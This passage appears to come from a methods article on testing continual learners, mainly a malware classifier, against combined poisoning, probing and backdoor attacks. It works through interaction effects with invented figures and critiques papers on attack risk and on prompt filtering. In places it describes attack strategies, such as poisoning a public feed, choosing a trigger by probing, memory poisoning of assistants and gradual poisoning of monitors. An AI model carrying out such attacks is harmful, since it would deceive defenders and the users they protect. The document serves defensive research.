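The attackers' probes go into the vendor's feed, as they would in practice, and the vendor may label and train on some of them. The researchers also need to probe the model to take measurements, but they should use a separate copy so that their probes don't change what the original model learns next.

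After every update, the researchers record four things:

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Test on unaltered files from every month and keep the full matrix of results |
| Forgetting | Compare each month's accuracy now with its accuracy when that month was new |
| Attack success | Count how much of a fixed set of malware the attackers can get classified as benign |
| Queries needed | Count the queries a standard attacker needs to get one file past a copy of the model |

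In the condition without attacks, attack success is the share of unaltered malware that the classifier misses. In the other conditions, each malware file carries the changes that the available attacks supply, such as a trigger, an evasive change or both. The researchers should also test those altered files on the clean learner to control for ordinary evasion.

In the basic version, the attackers do not share information. A coordinated attacker could use the answers to early probes to choose a trigger, or stop poisoning once the backdoor works. Testing both kinds of attacker would double the 12 conditions that combine threats, bringing the total from 16 to 28.

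### Calculating the interactions

Let H be the harm in a given condition, and let A, B and C stand for availability poisoning, probing and the backdoor. H₀ is the harm with no attack. If A and B had no effect on each other, their separate increases would add up, and the harm with both would be H_A + H_B − H₀. The pairwise interaction is the difference between the measured harm and that prediction:

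I_AB = H_AB − H_A − H_B + H₀

Suppose the experiment gave these invented rates of attack success at the end of the year, averaged over the possible orders:

| Threats present | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Probing | 20 |
| Backdoor | 30 |
| Poisoning and probing | 40 |
| Poisoning and backdoor | 35 |
| Probing and backdoor | 50 |
| All three | 80 |

The pairwise interactions are

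- poisoning and probing: 40 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 15
- poisoning and backdoor: 35 − 10 − 30 + 5 = 0
- probing and backdoor: 50 − 20 − 30 + 5 = 5

Poisoning alone raises the share of malware that gets through by only five percentage points, but it makes probing much more effective. It does not make the backdoor more effective.

The three-way interaction is the harm that neither the separate attacks nor the pairs explain:

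I_ABC = H_ABC − H_AB − H_AC − H_BC + H_A + H_B + H_C − H₀

Here the three-way interaction is 80 − 40 − 35 − 50 + 10 + 20 + 30 − 5 = 10 points. This means a backdoor raises the interaction between poisoning and probing by 10 points, to 80 − 35 − 50 + 30 = 25.

A vendor who had tested each attack only on its own would expect all three together to let through 50% of the malware. Accounting for interactions between pairs of attacks would raise the estimate to 70%. Only a test of all three together would show the actual rate of 80%.

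### Ceilings, scales and noise

Attack success cannot exceed 100%, and many published backdoors come close to that on their own. Suppose a backdoor succeeds 95% of the time, probing 40%, and unaltered malware 5%. Adding the two increases to the 5% baseline predicts 130%. Even if every file evaded detection when the attackers used both methods, the interaction would be 100 − 95 − 40 + 5 = −30, as if the attacks had hindered each other. Researchers should therefore weaken the attacks in pilot runs until the predicted sum is well below 100%. Accuracy has the opposite problem, because it cannot fall much further once a learner is close to guessing.

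The scale matters even without a ceiling, as it did for Pang and colleagues' joint attack. The same invented results produce quite different interactions in percentage points and in log-odds:

| Interaction | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and probing | 15 | 0.23 |
| Poisoning and backdoor | 0 | −0.52 |
| Probing and backdoor | 5 | −0.71 |
| All three | 10 | 0.92 |

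Probing and the backdoor reinforce each other on one scale and interfere on the other, but both scales are valid. A vendor who wants to know how many more infected files will reach customers should use percentage points, while a researcher studying how the attacks change the model's scores may prefer log-odds. Both should choose a scale before seeing the results. A claim of reinforcement is more convincing if it holds on both scales.

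Fixing the success rate and measuring the number of queries needed to reach it avoids some of this difficulty. For example, researchers could count the queries an attacker needs to get half the malware through, with and without a backdoor in the model. But some attackers will use all 1,000 queries and fail. Leaving them out would make the attack look easier than it is, and so would recording them as needing exactly 1,000, though to a lesser degree. It is better to report the share who failed and, if more than half succeed, the median number of queries across all attackers.

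Interactions are also noisier than the rates they are calculated from. If each condition has ten independent runs with a standard deviation of s, the average for one condition has a standard error of s/√10. A pairwise interaction combines four of these averages, so its standard error is twice as large. The three-way interaction combines eight, so its standard error is about 2.8 times that of a single average.

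With six poisoned sentences, the success rate of Waheed and colleagues' backdoor ranged from 2% to 34% across five runs, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. With that much variation, ten runs per condition would give the three-way interaction a standard error of about 11 points, more than the 10-point effect in the example. Using the same seeds in every condition should help, because some of the random variation then cancels out. If that is not enough, more runs are needed, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

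### Adding up harm over time

A result for December can miss an attack that did its damage in May. If sₜ is attack success after update t, and wₜ is the share of the year's files that the vendor's customers scan before the next update, then

H = Σ wₜ sₜ

gives the share of malware that would get through over the whole year, assuming that attackers send a constant proportion of malware. Suppose customers scan equal numbers of files in three months. One attack succeeds 60%, 20% and 10% of the time, and another succeeds 30% of the time in each month. Both average 30%, but the vendor could stop most of the first attack only by acting within weeks.

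Because H is a weighted sum, the interaction for the whole year is the same weighted sum of the monthly interactions, so opposite effects can cancel. If May and September have equal weight, two attacks that reinforce each other by 20 points in May and interfere by 20 points in September would show no interaction over those two months. The monthly results should therefore appear next to the total.

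A short experiment can also undercount harm that fades slowly. In the one-number learner used earlier to illustrate Hu and Duan's theory, a single poisoned task does the same total harm whatever the penalty h. But if researchers stop after the poisoned task and five clean ones, they record 98% of that harm when h = 1 and only 47% when h = 9, so the more stable learner seems about twice as safe.

The order of attacks creates a similar problem. In the 16-condition design, a backdoor tested alone begins in month 4, but one that follows poisoning begins in month 6 and has less time to fade. Suppose that by December a backdoor alone succeeds 30% of the time if it began in month 4 and 40% if it began in month 6, while one that follows poisoning succeeds 45% of the time. The interaction is 45 − 10 − 30 + 5 = 10 percentage points with the month-4 figure but zero with the month-6 figure, so the apparent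 interaction comes entirely from the difference in start dates.

To avoid this, researchers would test each attack and each pair at every point where it could begin. That takes 1 condition with no attack, 9 with one, 18 with two and 6 with three, or 34 in all. A smaller option is to use the 16 conditions only for comparing orders, and calculate interactions for one fixed order with matching dates, which needs eight conditions.

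### Threats that may not be realistic

Evaluating all three threats is wasteful if a deployed system faces only one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay for models that resist attack, because many attacks are unlikely and ordinary security measures can stop others more cheaply.

They support this with a calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. Every attack fools the ordinary model. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

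z = pA

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it, before counting the extra cost of training. Few defenses reduce accuracy so little.

Raff and colleagues then rate each kind of attack by how much the attacker knows. For an attacker without inside knowledge, they consider evasion realistic, model theft solvable with existing tools, and poisoning unrealistic. A company can sign each file and its label cryptographically when it collects them, detect any later change, and restore an older copy of the data. Among eight case studies of supposedly real attacks, they found no poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge. If they are right, a company could drop every condition that includes availability poisoning or a backdoor, leaving only 2 of the 16.

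This argument is good for a company that trains on its own records, with labels from its own staff, but much weaker for a malware vendor. A signature proves that a file has not changed since the vendor collected it, but the attacker in the malware example altered the file before uploading it. The antivirus engines may even label that file correctly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still poison data at its source and consider this harder, but it is how attackers normally poison a public feed.

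They excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began producing racist messages. This is reasonable for a study of automated attacks, but it leaves out a well-known case of outsiders poisoning a system that kept learning. Microsoft later found another such case, in which companies were planting recommendations in assistants' memories.

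The calculation itself is sensitive to the cost of an attack. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10 and the other values unchanged, it would be worth giving up as much as 8.7 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues also set the values for each kind of attack by judgement, rating each attack separately. Their table therefore doesn't account for an attack that is unlikely to succeed alone but becomes practical after another.

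They treat retraining as a defence because a quarterly update can stop an evasion attack from working. But in a continual learner, each update also gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. A vendor has to work out which threats its data sources make possible before choosing which conditions to run, and should leave out conditions for the rest.

### Conditions that multiply

Adding a factor to the design often multiplies the work. These are the totals for several versions, with three learners and ten seeds each:

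| Version | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset, in one fixed order | 8 | 240 |
| Every order | 16 | 480 |
| Every order, plus two controls for total poison | 18 | 540 |
| Every order, with independent and coordinated attackers | 28 | 840 |
| Every order and every starting date | 34 | 1,020 |
| Every order, with no defence and each of two defences | 48 | 1,440 |

Combining several of these additions would soon require many thousands of runs, and the table is still based on one dataset and one strength per attack. Waheed and colleagues' results for privacy training suggest that one strength is not enough. If each attack could be absent or present at one of three strengths, there would be 4³ = 64 conditions to test, even without varying the order of the attacks.

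The basic experiment is affordable for small models. Kluss and Bunzel reported 4,480 runs in their study of blocked learning. Most research groups could not carry out 480 training runs of a large language model, and even fine-tuning one that many times would be expensive.

Researchers could save effort by testing only five conditions: no attack, each attack alone and all three together. But a defender would then not know which combination to prevent. In the invented example, researchers would learn that 30 of the 80 points come from interactions, but not that the interaction between poisoning and probing accounts for half of those 30.

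A better way to reduce the number of runs is to start by testing all eight subsets of the three attacks in one order on one learner, which takes 80 runs with ten seeds. The researchers could then add orders, learners and strengths only where an interaction looks large or uncertain. This could miss interactions that occur only in other orders, so they should base the first order on a plausible attack, such as probing to design the trigger, planting the backdoor, then lowering accuracy. They should also repeat any striking result with new seeds, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect.

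### Results that one score hides

Ranking learners on a shared test requires a single score, but an average can hide large differences between them. In the invented example, the average attack success over the eight subsets is 33.75%. A second learner that missed 33.75% of malware in every condition would get the same score, even though it would be far worse than the first learner with no attack, when the first misses only 5%, and far better under all three attacks, when the first misses 80%.

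Averaging the metrics is no more reliable, because a learner that fails at its tasks can still score well on forgetting and backdoor resistance.

A vendor still has to choose one learner, which means weighing the conditions somehow. If P(S) is the probability of facing the set of threats S, and H(S) is the resulting harm, the expected harm is

Σ P(S) H(S)

where the sum covers all eight subsets. This is close to how Raff and colleagues define risk, as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. The probabilities belong to the vendor and not to the test. They also cannot come from multiplying the chances of the separate attacks, because an attacker who has gone to the trouble of probing a model may be more likely to poison it too.

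Researchers should therefore report the harm in every condition, with its uncertainty, and let users decide how to weight the conditions. If a summary is needed, giving both the average harm and the harm in the worst condition is more informative than giving either alone. Even the worst condition depends on which attacks the researchers included.

### Tests that go out of date

Once a test is public, defenders can tune their systems to pass it and attackers can avoid the methods it contains. A learner might block every trigger in a 2026 test but none of those attackers use by 2028. A good score could then make the vendor less watchful. Cinà and colleagues found a related weakness in research on defences, where few studies design attacks to get around a particular defence and the backdoor attacks that do so tend to break the same few defences.

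In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues mathematically against relying on any fixed set of protections. The argument concerns language models whose operators block forbidden prompts. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". For a large n, this must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of length n or less.

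A program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms this statement for some x, and then output that x. The program needs to store little more than the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so it is much shorter than n. If the checker ever confirmed the statement, this short program would output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never confirm it, even where it is true.

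Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any finite set of rules, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules. NIST (2026) announced the result in June as support for moving to continuous monitoring and updating.

The proof establishes less than that. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would let no harmful ones through, so the conclusion can apply only to filters that allow legitimate use, and the theorem does not show how often those would fail. The theorem is also about prompts, so it applies to tests of continual learners only by analogy. The practical advice is still sound because attackers can see which defences are popular and design new attacks.

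A test could have a fixed part, which lets researchers compare results over time, and a changing part, in which people try to defeat the current defences with the same budget of files and queries. Replacing the whole test every year would keep it current but make it impossible to tell whether learners had improved. Whenever the organizers revised the changing part, they would also run it on a few older learners. If the attack success rate against an old learner rose from 30% to 50%, the new attacks would be stronger, and a new learner with a rate of 40% might be an improvement.

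Continuous monitoring also needs testing. A defence that keeps learning from new attacks is itself a continual learner, so attackers can poison it gradually with a method like Huang and colleagues' Boiling Frog attack. For a vendor that updates its defences each month, the evaluation would have to include the monitor, the rules for labelling what it flags and the decision to restore an older model, and it would have to let attackers send data to all of them.
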